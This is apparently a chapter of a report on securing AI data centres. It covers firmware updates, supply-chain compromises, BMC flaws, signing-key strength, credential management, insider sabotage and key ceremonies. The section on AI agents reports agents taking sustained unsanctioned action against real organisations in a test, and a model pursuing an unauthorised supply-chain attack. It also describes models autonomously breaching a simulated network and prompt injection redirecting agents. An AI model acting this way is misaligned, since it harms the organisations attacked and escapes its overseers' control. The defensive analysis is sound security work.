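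*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), distinguishes an authentic update from an authorised one. An update is authentic if it comes from the maker and nobody has altered it. It is authorised if someone with the right to permit its installation, usually the device's owner, has done so. Installation should therefore require both the maker's signature and this permission, so that neither the maker nor an administrator can install an update alone.

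An old update with a known flaw still has a genuine signature, so a signature alone does not prove that an update is safe. With *rollback protection*, the device compares version numbers and refuses to go back to an earlier version, or allows it only under special conditions. Regenscheid gives the example of requiring someone to be physically present. This requirement stops a remote attacker, but the draft acknowledges that it leaves devices open to rogue administrators and others with physical access.

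### When the update itself is the problem

The most damaging compromises happen while software is being built, because the altered software passes every later check. Around 2020, Russian intelligence officers broke into the systems where SolarWinds, an American software company, built its network-management program Orion, and added a back door. SolarWinds signed the altered program and sent it out as a normal update. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the US government later found that the intruders had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

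An outsider can gain the same position openly, as happened with XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. One volunteer largely maintained it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning that volunteer's trust, became a maintainer, and released versions with a back door in February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door about five weeks later while investigating why some logins took half a second too long. The affected versions had not yet reached most stable Linux systems.

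Independent rebuilding, in which another team compiles the same source code on separate machines and compares the result with the maker's file, might have caught the SolarWinds back door. A difference between the files shows that something entered during the build. Rebuilding does not help if a trusted contributor puts malicious code in the source, where only a careful reader would notice it. AI developers are exposed to both problems because they rely heavily on public code. Guo and Tomlinson cite PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit whose test versions pulled in a malicious package in December 2022.

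In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a supplier of security software, accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Some of CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to run older, proven versions of its software. That choice did not apply to the small data files that tell the software which threats to look for, and a fault in one of these files caused the July 2024 outage. Customers thought they controlled which updates were installed, but CrowdStrike controlled this type. It has since given customers more control over them. Operators should ask every supplier which of its updates bypass their approval.

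### Protect, detect and recover

NIST released the final version of its firmware guidelines, SP 800-193, in May 2018. Regenscheid's draft organises them around protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any change that gets through, and restoring a good copy. A server may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, and losing just one may stop the whole machine from starting.

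All three functions depend on a *root of trust*, a hardware component that checks everything that starts after it. Its correctness is assumed because, as Regenscheid explains, nothing else in the machine can detect a root of trust that misbehaves. Makers therefore keep it small and either make it unchangeable or check every change to it. A network card or disk controller without its own root of trust can use another device's, but then it is only as safe as that device.

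When a server starts, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Under *verified boot*, the machine refuses to run a piece that fails the check. Under *measured boot*, it keeps a record of every piece and can carry on. The record uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the original. A security chip stores a running value and updates it at each step:

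new value = H(old value ‖ H(next piece of firmware))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, altered firmware cannot remove its own entry afterwards. That would require finding a different sequence of pieces that produces the same final value, which is not feasible with a modern hash function.

An operator reads the record through *attestation*, in which a device signs a statement of the firmware and software it is running. The operator's server sends the device a random number, and the device signs it together with its recorded values so that an attacker can't replay an old response. The server then compares the values with those of approved firmware and can keep the machine off the network if they don't match.

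Attestation, which compares the firmware's fingerprint with an approved list, is a strong check for firmware altered after the maker signed it. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds back door, because the malicious version was the official one and its fingerprint would have been on the list. Attestation also depends on accurate lists, and with hundreds of processors per server and frequent updates, staff may get used to dismissing mismatches.

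Recovery limits the damage when the other two fail. For example, a server can keep a second copy of its firmware in separate storage and restore it automatically. Regenscheid accepts that some machines can only detect a fault, and says these should alert an administrator or refuse to start. That is reasonable for one server, but if an attacker corrupts a whole hall at once, refusing to start would take thousands of machines offline.

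### Why the management controller matters most

If an operator could secure the firmware of only one component, the BMC would usually be the best choice because it has so much control over the rest of the server. Administrators also reach the BMC over a network, whereas attacks on the firmware that starts the main processor generally require full access to the server first. Guo and Tomlinson list a successful attack on the BMC as one way to get that access. Many server makers buy their BMC software from the same few suppliers, so one flaw can affect competing brands.

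AMI, an American firmware company, supplies MegaRAC, one of the most widely used BMC packages. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let attackers take full administrative control remotely without a password. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA did not identify the attackers or their victims.

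An attacker with this access could install malicious firmware or permanently damage the hardware. Eclypsium also warns that an attacker could use one compromised BMC to attack others on the management network and put thousands of servers into endless restarts, which staff could stop only by going to the machines. If each of 10,000 servers needed ten minutes of work, ten technicians would each need about 21 eight-hour shifts to repair them all. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the worst case, but the attack it describes requires only the basic functions of a BMC and a flat management network.

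AMI had published a fix in March, but each server maker then had to adapt it to its own products before operators could install it. US federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium advises operators to list all their BMCs, find those with affected versions, and separate the management network from other networks. Making the list can be difficult because many companies do not know whose software runs their BMCs.

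Researchers at the security company Binarly found that the BMC on a Supermicro board could accept altered firmware as if Supermicro had signed it. On one model, Binarly's altered firmware ran whether or not the board's root-of-trust feature was on. Supermicro's first fix, in January 2025, failed, as did a second round of fixes after Binarly disclosed more flaws that September. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) examined the third round, released in January 2026, and concluded that it solved the problem.

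Supermicro lists more than 100 affected products in the last round and says it knows of no malicious use. An attacker first needs administrator rights on the BMC, but this requirement offers less protection against insiders. An administrator's access normally ends when the company cancels the password, but these flaws could have let a disgruntled administrator leave behind firmware that kept working after their dismissal and survived the installation of a new operating system.

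Criminals or spies have already used this kind of persistence. An implant called ILObleed, which researchers discovered in 2021 on Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, repeatedly wiped disks and survived both a reinstalled operating system and new drives. Ars Technica (2025) reported that a fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for four years. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could also remain when a cloud company rented a whole server to a new customer. Such companies need to reinstall and verify the BMC firmware between customers as well as erase the disks.

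These fixes are unlikely to end the problem. In July 2026 Supermicro disclosed another serious BMC flaw, which an attacker with a valid login could use to run code or disable the controller, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026*. Using a separate management network, limiting the number of logins and attesting the BMC itself will help against undiscovered flaws.

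### How long a signing key stays safe

Ivanov also noticed that Supermicro had kept the same signing key after its fixes. Other checks now block the old, flawed firmware, but replacing the key would have been a cleaner solution. Replacing a key is difficult if its public half is permanently fixed in a chip, so the key has to stay strong for as long as the machine lasts.

Many devices use RSA, a signature system whose public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor the product into those primes can work out the private key and sign firmware in the maker's name. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu broke the public record for factoring such numbers with one of 862 bits. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke it again, factoring an 896-bit number with Claude, the company's AI model, and posted the two primes on a page titled *RSA-896* (2026). Claude adapted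 existing software to run on GPUs. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running throughout.

The work needed to factor a number N with the best known general method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This formula leaves out a correction for smaller numbers, so the results are only a guide. A 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard as RSA-896 by this estimate and would take around 900 GPU-years, or about ten months on a cluster of the size Weis used. Abilene's roughly one million accelerators could in theory break it in eight hours, although the last stage of the calculation is hard to divide among so many chips. A 2048-bit key would take the same campus about a million years.

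Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Google DeepMind's AI agents then found ways to factor such keys and forge signatures with them using fewer resources, though 2048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Another group had already forged 1024-bit signatures in September without factoring the key. Schneier (2026) noted that its method works only on signatures without padding, the standard extra formatting that real systems generally use.

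It is hard to establish whether data-centre equipment still relies on 1024-bit keys, because nobody seems to have published a count for firmware and outsiders rarely look at the public key, which may sit in a chip. Websites no longer use such keys because, as McPherrin (2026) notes in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, the rules for web certificates dropped them more than a decade ago. NIST stopped approving them for new federal signatures after 2013. Modern servers probably use longer keys. Controllers for power and cooling are a greater concern, because they can stay in service for 20 years and some predate these changes.

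In 2009 a hobbyist factored the 512-bit key that Texas Instruments used to sign the operating system of a popular calculator, which took about ten weeks on an ordinary computer. Owners could then install whatever software they liked. A state that did the same to the signing key for a chiller's controller could install malicious firmware on it. Operators should therefore ask suppliers how long each signing key is and whether the device can accept a new one. If the key is 1024 bits and can't be changed, they can replace the device or keep it on a network that outsiders can't reach.

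A long key can still be weak if the maker generates it badly. Schneier also described research that found weak RSA keys in real use that contained long runs of zeros. Quantum computers may eventually break 2048-bit keys, and the NSA wants US national-security systems to use only quantum-resistant signatures for software and firmware by 2030, when a server bought in 2026 could still be running.

### Patching quickly or waiting

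Installing updates quickly reduces exposure to firmware attacks like ILObleed, but waiting gives others time to find faults like the one in CrowdStrike's update. The right delay for an update depends on whether attackers are likely to use the flaw it fixes before someone else discovers a problem with the update.

Avoiding harm in the three cases above would have required very different delays in installing updates. A few hours would have been enough to avoid the CrowdStrike crash, and five or six weeks for XZ Utils. The SolarWinds back door went undiscovered for about nine months, far longer than anyone could responsibly leave a network program without updates. It also stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a short test would have shown nothing unusual.

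Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one update in 1,000 is harmful and that other customers would discover 80% of the harmful ones within a week. Waiting a week then avoids a 0.08% chance of harm. If the flaw that the update fixes has a 0.01% daily chance of letting an attacker in, waiting adds a risk of about 0.07%, so the choice hardly matters. Once attackers are using the flaw, the daily chance might be 1%, and a week's wait would add nearly 7%. CISA's catalogue is useful because it identifies flaws that attackers are known to have used. Guo and Tomlinson add that the average time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use has fallen sharply since 2018, partly because AI helps attackers, so a delay that was safe a few years ago may not be safe now.

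Operators can partly avoid having to choose between updating quickly and testing first. They can install an update on a few machines, wait a day, and then extend it in stages, so that a faulty update stops 1% of the servers instead of all of them. Meanwhile, they can isolate the machines that are still vulnerable or turn off the vulnerable feature. If a training cluster needs the same versions on every server, the operator needs a small separate group of servers for tests.

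*Countersigning* applies two-person integrity to companies by giving the operator a veto over updates. The operator's engineers test each update and add a signature to the maker's, and the machines accept only updates with both. Someone who stole the maker's private key could forge an update but not install it, and the maker could not install a faulty update on its own. The operator has to guard another key and keep people available to sign urgent fixes at night, and the process would have missed the SolarWinds back door unless the tests were very good. Countersigning is still worthwhile for BMCs in sensitive halls, where a bad update could affect everything at once. Many devices accept only the maker's key, so buyers may need to ask for this feature before they order.

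### Bans on foreign equipment

None of these checks works well if the manufacturer is hostile or under a government's orders, because it can write malicious code, sign it and publish its fingerprint as approved. This weakness is the best argument for banning suppliers from certain countries.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that could exclude suppliers it considers high-risk from critical sectors, including cloud computing. The American approach has been less consistent. Reuters reported in February that the Trump administration had shelved planned restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres before a meeting with China's leader. The next month, the US Federal Communications Commission blocked approval of new foreign-made consumer routers. From December 2027, an older law will forbid US agencies to buy products containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers.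 To comply, a seller must know who made every chip in a server, the same information that Thiergart and colleagues want operators to collect.

China has similar worries about American products. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete.

Bans have a mixed record against the problems in this section. A ban on Chinese suppliers would not have prevented the incidents involving SolarWinds, AMI and CrowdStrike, which are all American companies. A ban can also cut off security updates for equipment already in use, so the router decision needed a temporary exemption for existing models. Bans may also leave buyers with fewer suppliers, whereas the SL5 draft recommends supplier diversity so that one compromise does not affect everything. They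 therefore make more sense for components with a lot of control over a system and a permanent connection to their maker, such as BMCs and network switches, than for metal racks or passive cables.

### Location checks and remote disabling in AI chips

US officials want to know where exported AI chips end up, and some also want to be able to disable chips that reach people who should not have them. Locating a chip and disabling it are separate powers, though public arguments often treat them as one.

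A location check can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A reply that fast to a server in Abu Dhabi would show that the chip was not in China, the nearest part of which is over 2,000 km away. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. The check also does not reveal who is using the chip, which matters because a company in China can rent one in Malaysia.

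The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote-shutdown functions. Nvidia denied this and argued in August that such a function would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". In December 2025 it announced software that customers can choose to install to see where their own chips are, and said the software could not shut the chips down.

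Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can disable. It is probably still right about remote disabling. A command that can stop every exported chip has to depend on a key or server, and anyone who stole or misused that key could deliberately cause a failure like CrowdStrike's. American allies would be exposed too, as would American companies if all chips had the function. Supporters can answer that the command might require several signatures or stop only chips that fail repeated location checks. Those safeguards would reduce the danger, but the command would still be a new way to stop a data centre, and owners could not refuse it.

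Location checks are easier to justify, since a thief who stole the checking key would learn roughly where some chips are but could not stop them. However, they conflict with the strictest security designs, because a chip on the SL5 draft's isolated network could not respond to a server elsewhere. An inspector would have to install a trusted checking device inside the facility, and that device would need the same supply-chain checks as the servers.

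Whatever Nvidia's chips contain, chip makers already have a weaker form of the power to disable chips, because a signed firmware update can stop a chip from working. Operators can protect themselves by declining the update, but not where updates install automatically.

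## Passwords, keys and administrator accounts

Tampering with a server before delivery takes long preparation, but someone who steals an administrator's password can do much of the same damage within minutes and from another country, because the computer checks the password, not who entered it. Some systems also check whether the request comes from a known device or an expected place. Once logged in, the thief has all the administrator's powers. The logs record the thief's actions under the administrator's name, which can delay discovery and cast suspicion on an innocent employee.

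### From issue to revocation

A privileged credential passes through five stages:

1. *Issue.* An identity system creates the credential after someone confirms who the user is and what the job requires. A help desk that replaces forgotten passwords is often the weak point. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its contractor Cognizant had given new passwords to an impostor on the phone in 2023 without checking the caller's identity. Clorox claimed $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility.
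2. *Storage.* The user remembers the credential or keeps it on a device. The system that checks a password should keep only its hash, so that someone who copies the database still has to guess the passwords.
3. *Use.* After a login, the system usually gives the user's computer a *token*, a signed digital pass that accompanies later requests. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so stealing one can be as good as stealing the password.
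4. *Rotation.* The operator replaces the credential at intervals, and any copy stolen earlier stops working. Replacement can also break systems that still expect the old credential, so staff tend to put it off.
5. *Revocation.* The operator cancels the credential early, for example when someone leaves. This has to cover all of the person's accounts and end any session that is already open.

A thief who controls the identity system gains everyone's access, rather than the single administrator's access that a stolen password would give, because they can create accounts, reset passwords and issue tokens in any name. Control of a system that approves access requests is nearly as useful, since the thief can approve their own. Operators should guard both systems at least as strictly as the servers that hold model weights.

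### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a single private key to steal State Department emails from Microsoft's cloud. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system signs a token with a private key, and the mail server checks the signature. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained one of these keys, so it could make tokens for other people's accounts and open their mail without a password. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of officials and industry experts.

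Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it rotated its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021, after a major outage linked to that process, it stopped rotating them. No automatic system alerted staff to ageing keys. A separate flaw let the consumer key open business and government mailboxes too, which gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on the service. The group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

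The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alert they had written went off. The alert had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway. It relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access. The intrusion may have started earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days.

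Microsoft has never established how Storm-0558 got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider while the key was being created. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered a theft by unknown means far more serious than an explained one, because Microsoft cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that the thieves used.

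The panel concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys. Rotation would have retired that key but might not have stopped the attack, because a thief who still had a way in might have taken the next one too. Properly separating the consumer and business systems is a safer defence, since it would have protected the government mailboxes however the key was stolen.

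Other cloud companies had already changed their designs after Chinese hackers attacked Google and others in 2009. Google records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so a forged one fails even if its signature is valid. Amazon's customers sign each request separately, and each signature authorises only that action, so a stolen signature cannot be used for others. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so stealing one customer's keys does not expose the others.

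### Two dismissed brothers and 96 databases

Failing to revoke a dismissed employee's access can lead to damage within an hour. In February 2025 a Washington software contractor dismissed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal record. The company served more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them in Ashburn, Virginia. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, says that Bloomberg identified the company as Opexus.

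According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company fired the brothers in a remote meeting at about 4:50 p.m. and disabled Sohaib's account at about the same time, so his attempt to connect five minutes later failed. Muneeb was still connected and began deleting government databases at 4:56. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96, an average of one every 35 seconds. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. That evening he copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his company laptop, which nobody had collected.

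Muneeb Akhter pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury convicted his brother Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The court had set Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The department's case page lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not name the defendant.

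The company was right to end the two men's access but did it in the wrong order. It should have listed every account they held, cancelled them all just before the meeting, and closed their open connections. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues also acted after a setback at work, so a dismissal is one of the few moments when an operator can predict the danger. The Record reports that some agencies permanently lost several days of public-records requests, which suggests the backups were incomplete too.

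The case also involved poor password storage. On 1 February Sohaib had looked up the password of a person who had complained to the EEOC and passed it to his brother. Looking it up would have been much harder if the database had held only hashes. Muneeb also took about 5,400 usernames and passwords, and hundreds of them worked on the victims' email accounts because people had reused their passwords.

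### Keeping keys in hardware

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates a private key and does not release it in readable form. Other computers send it data, and it returns a signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists storing keys in HSMs among the best practices of cloud companies. An intruder who reaches an HSM can still use it to sign data, but only while the access lasts, and each request can leave a record. A thief who copies a key, by contrast, can use it on their own computers until someone cancels it.

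Staff can carry a security key that plugs into a laptop. The key signs a fresh challenge at each login, and the signature is valid only for the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. The token that the laptop receives after login can still be stolen. In 2021 Storm-0558 captured such a token from a Microsoft engineer whose computer it had already compromised, and used it to enter the company's network. Operators can reduce this risk by making tokens short-lived and tying each one to a device or session.

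### Temporary access and second approvals

Many administrators have *standing access*, meaning that their accounts always have elevated powers. The alternative is to grant those powers for one task at a time. For example, an engineer who has to repair a storage server submits a request that names the machine and the fault. Once a colleague approves it, the system issues a credential that works on that server and expires after, say, two hours, so nobody has to remember to revoke it.

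If 50 administrators have standing access, thieves have 438,000 account-hours a year to exploit. If each administrator needs elevated privileges for only four hours a week, temporary access cuts that to 10,400 account-hours, about 2.4% of the original total. The real benefit is smaller, because a thief who has taken over an administrator's laptop can wait for the next approved task or submit a plausible request.

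Security then depends on how carefully requests are approved. An approver who receives 40 requests a day will probably stop reading them, and one who doesn't understand the system can't judge them properly, which was a problem with Microsoft's digital escorts. Approvers should also come from outside the requester's team where possible. A rule that any two employees had to agree would have let the Akhter twins approve each other's requests before their dismissal.

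*Dual authorisation* applies the same idea to individual actions, much as two-person integrity does to a room. The software holds a dangerous command, such as deleting a database or copying model weights, until a second person approves it. The approval has to cover the exact command, so the requester can't change it afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues want dual authorisation for critical operations on the most sensitive AI models. It would also have been appropriate for the Ashburn databases, because deleting 96 databases in an hour is almost never routine.

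The rule only constrains people who use the software that enforces it. Someone who controls the underlying server may be able to erase the database's files directly, and an administrator of the approval system may be able to turn the rule off, so changes to the approval system also need two people. The operator should copy logs immediately to a system that its ordinary administrators cannot alter, since an intruder may try to erase them, as Muneeb Akhter did.

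### The internet's root-key ceremony

Some keys are so important that no employee, however well vetted, should be able to use them alone. One protects the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with this single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key at two sites in the United States.

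The key signs other, shorter-lived keys about four times a year in a public ceremony. It works roughly like this:

1. A Ceremony Administrator, who runs the script, enters the secure room with an Internal Witness, who records what happens.
2. Two Safe Security Controllers each open a different safe. One safe contains the HSMs that hold the root key, and the other contains the tokens that activate them.
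3. At least three of the site's seven Crypto Officers unlock their own boxes in the second safe and take out their tokens. The Crypto Officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and they carry the box keys home between ceremonies.
4. The participants check the numbered seals on the equipment against the record of the previous ceremony.
5. The administrator activates an HSM with the three tokens and connects it to a laptop that has no network connection. Everyone compares the hash of the file awaiting signature with the expected one, and the HSM signs it.
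6. The participants reseal the equipment and return it to the safes. PTI publishes the video, script and logs.

A separate group, the Recovery Key Share Holders, keeps parts of a secret used to restore the key from a backup. An AI company couldn't broadcast a ceremony for its own keys, but it could invite outside witnesses and let auditors watch a recording.

Shared control still depends on the people involved. Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) requires background checks at least every five years where national law allows them. Any past conviction for a computer crime may normally lead to rejection, a rule that might well have kept the Akhters out. As soon as a manager knows that a worker is leaving, they must alert all the administrators concerned, and they must end the worker's privileges at the moment of departure. A guard must attend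 every dismissal. A company that fires people by video call can't have a guard present, so it has to rely even more on cancelling accounts in time.

### How many holders have to be corrupt

A system that needs m of n holders to act together fails if at least m of them are corrupt. If each is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up from k = m to k = n

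where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For three of seven holders with a 1% risk each, the largest term is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, and the total is about 0.0034%, or 1 in 29,000. A single holder would have been a 1% risk.

A higher threshold makes theft less likely but increases the chance that the key can't be used. The table assumes seven holders, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt and a separate 5% chance of being unable to attend.

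| Holders needed | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few can attend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | Under 0.000001% |
| 3 | 0.0034% | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 0.0000002% | 0.38% |
| 7 | Practically zero | 30% |

Requiring all seven would therefore be a bad choice for a key that people need on a fixed date. Lost tokens are a worse problem than missed flights because the losses accumulate. If two holders lose their tokens and nobody replaces the tokens, a three-of-seven system becomes three-of-five. After three more losses, the key is unusable unless there is a backup.

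A faulty safe lock delayed PTI's February 2020 ceremony by four days. The pandemic then stopped most Crypto Officers from travelling, so some sent their box keys to staff and watched the April ceremony remotely. The HSM signed enough keys for nine months instead of three, to reduce the need for another meeting. The response was sensible, but it meant employees briefly held keys that outsiders were supposed to control.

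The formula's weakest assumption is that each holder is corrupted independently of the others. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a single event corrupts all seven holders, such as an order from a shared employer or a government with power over them all. The total risk rises from 0.0034% to about 0.103%, and nearly all of it comes from that event. Choosing holders with different employers and home countries, and using tokens from more than one maker, would help much more than finding an eighth trustworthy person, which would hardly help.

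Coercion and collusion also raise p. If pressure from a state raises each holder's risk from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least three are corrupt rises to 2.6%, about 750 times as high. One holder can also recruit two friends who did not start out corrupt. Publishing the holders' names, as PTI does, lets outsiders check that the holders are independent but also gives an attacker a list of people to approach. A company guarding model weights should probably reveal the names only to its auditors.

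Other systems split the key itself. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a threshold of three uses a random parabola

y = s + ax + bx²

where s is the secret, and each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and reveal s. Two points are consistent with every possible value of s, so two corrupt holders learn nothing. (Real systems use whole-number arithmetic with a fixed limit in place of an ordinary graph.) When the holders combine their shares, however, the complete key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it.

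### Emergency accounts and machine credentials

Strict approvals can lock out the people trying to fix an outage. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. It also disabled the tools engineers would normally have used to repair the fault, so they had to go to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down.

Operators keep a few emergency accounts that work when the identity system fails. These accounts skip the usual approvals, which makes them attractive to a thief. The operator can split the password between two sealed envelopes in different safes, send an alert to several people at every login, and change the password after each use. Staff also have to practise using the accounts, because one that nobody has tried for two years may not work.

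Most of the credentials in a large data centre probably belong to programs. Backup software logs in to storage servers, and monitoring software logs in to nearly everything. These accounts aren't tied to an employee whose departure would prompt someone to cancel them, and staff are afraid to change a password when they don't know what depends on it. The Microsoft signing key remained valid for a similar reason.

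In October 2023 intruders stole some of the credentials of Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of web traffic, from Okta, a company that manages logins for thousands of businesses. Cloudflare failed to replace the credentials for one token and three machine accounts because it thought they were unused. These four were enough for the intruders to enter its internal systems in November. They also tried to reach a new data centre in São Paulo but failed. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its makers, who inspected it and found nothing.

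The best remedy is to stop giving programs permanent passwords. A server can instead prove its identity through attestation and receive a credential that expires within hours, which makes rotation automatic. Someone must still be responsible for each machine account and regularly confirm that it is needed.

### AI agents with administrator rights

An AI agent that repairs servers or manages training runs also needs credentials. It works faster than Muneeb Akhter did, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page or log file may redirect it. It may also do harm unprompted. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, describes a 2026 incident in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised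 supply-chain attack.

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat but leave measures specific to misaligned models to later drafts. Many of the measures for human administrators also apply to AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity instead of using an engineer's account, so that the logs show which of them acted. Its credentials should cover one task and expire soon afterwards, and a person should approve any deletion or any copying of weights. Two copies of the same model should not count as two approvers. They are even less independent than two people who share an employer, because an input that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other.

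Attackers can also use AI agents. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

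Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed the access that day.

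Neither account suggests that the agents came close to a data centre's controls. But salary records and private messages, like stolen vetting files, could help an attacker choose which insiders to recruit. Business software also tends to collect tokens for other systems, so an operator should know what each outside product can reach and be able to cancel its access quickly.

A British test measured what an attack costs once an intruder has some access. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's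 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is good evidence that it would succeed on this network at least three times in four, but much weaker evidence about other networks. The cost also excludes the price of obtaining the first login and a model without safeguards.

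Even so, $168 is only about a sixth of the $1,000 limit RAND set for its weakest category of attacker, the amateur. Safeguards on commercial models should keep most amateurs from making such attacks for now. But the AI Security Institute has also found that leading open models, which anyone can download and modify, match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

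Turning one ordinary login into control of a network used to take skilled labour, which gave operators some protection. Operators should now assume that it takes little skilled labour, and limit what any single credential can reach. Monitoring may still work well, since nobody was watching the simulated network during those five hours to notice an intruder and cancel the stolen access.

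## Designs that limit what operators can reach

Vetting, escorts and approvals are meant to keep access from people who would misuse it. Designers can also assume that some insider or supplier is already hostile, and arrange the machines so that their access is of little use. An administrator might then control every server in a hall without being able to read the model running on them.

### A confidential-computing job

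Encryption can protect data on disks and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and an administrator can then read it from memory. *Confidential computing* means processing data inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of hardware-protected memory that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The processor keeps the operating system out of the TEE and disables the tools programmers normally use to inspect a running program.

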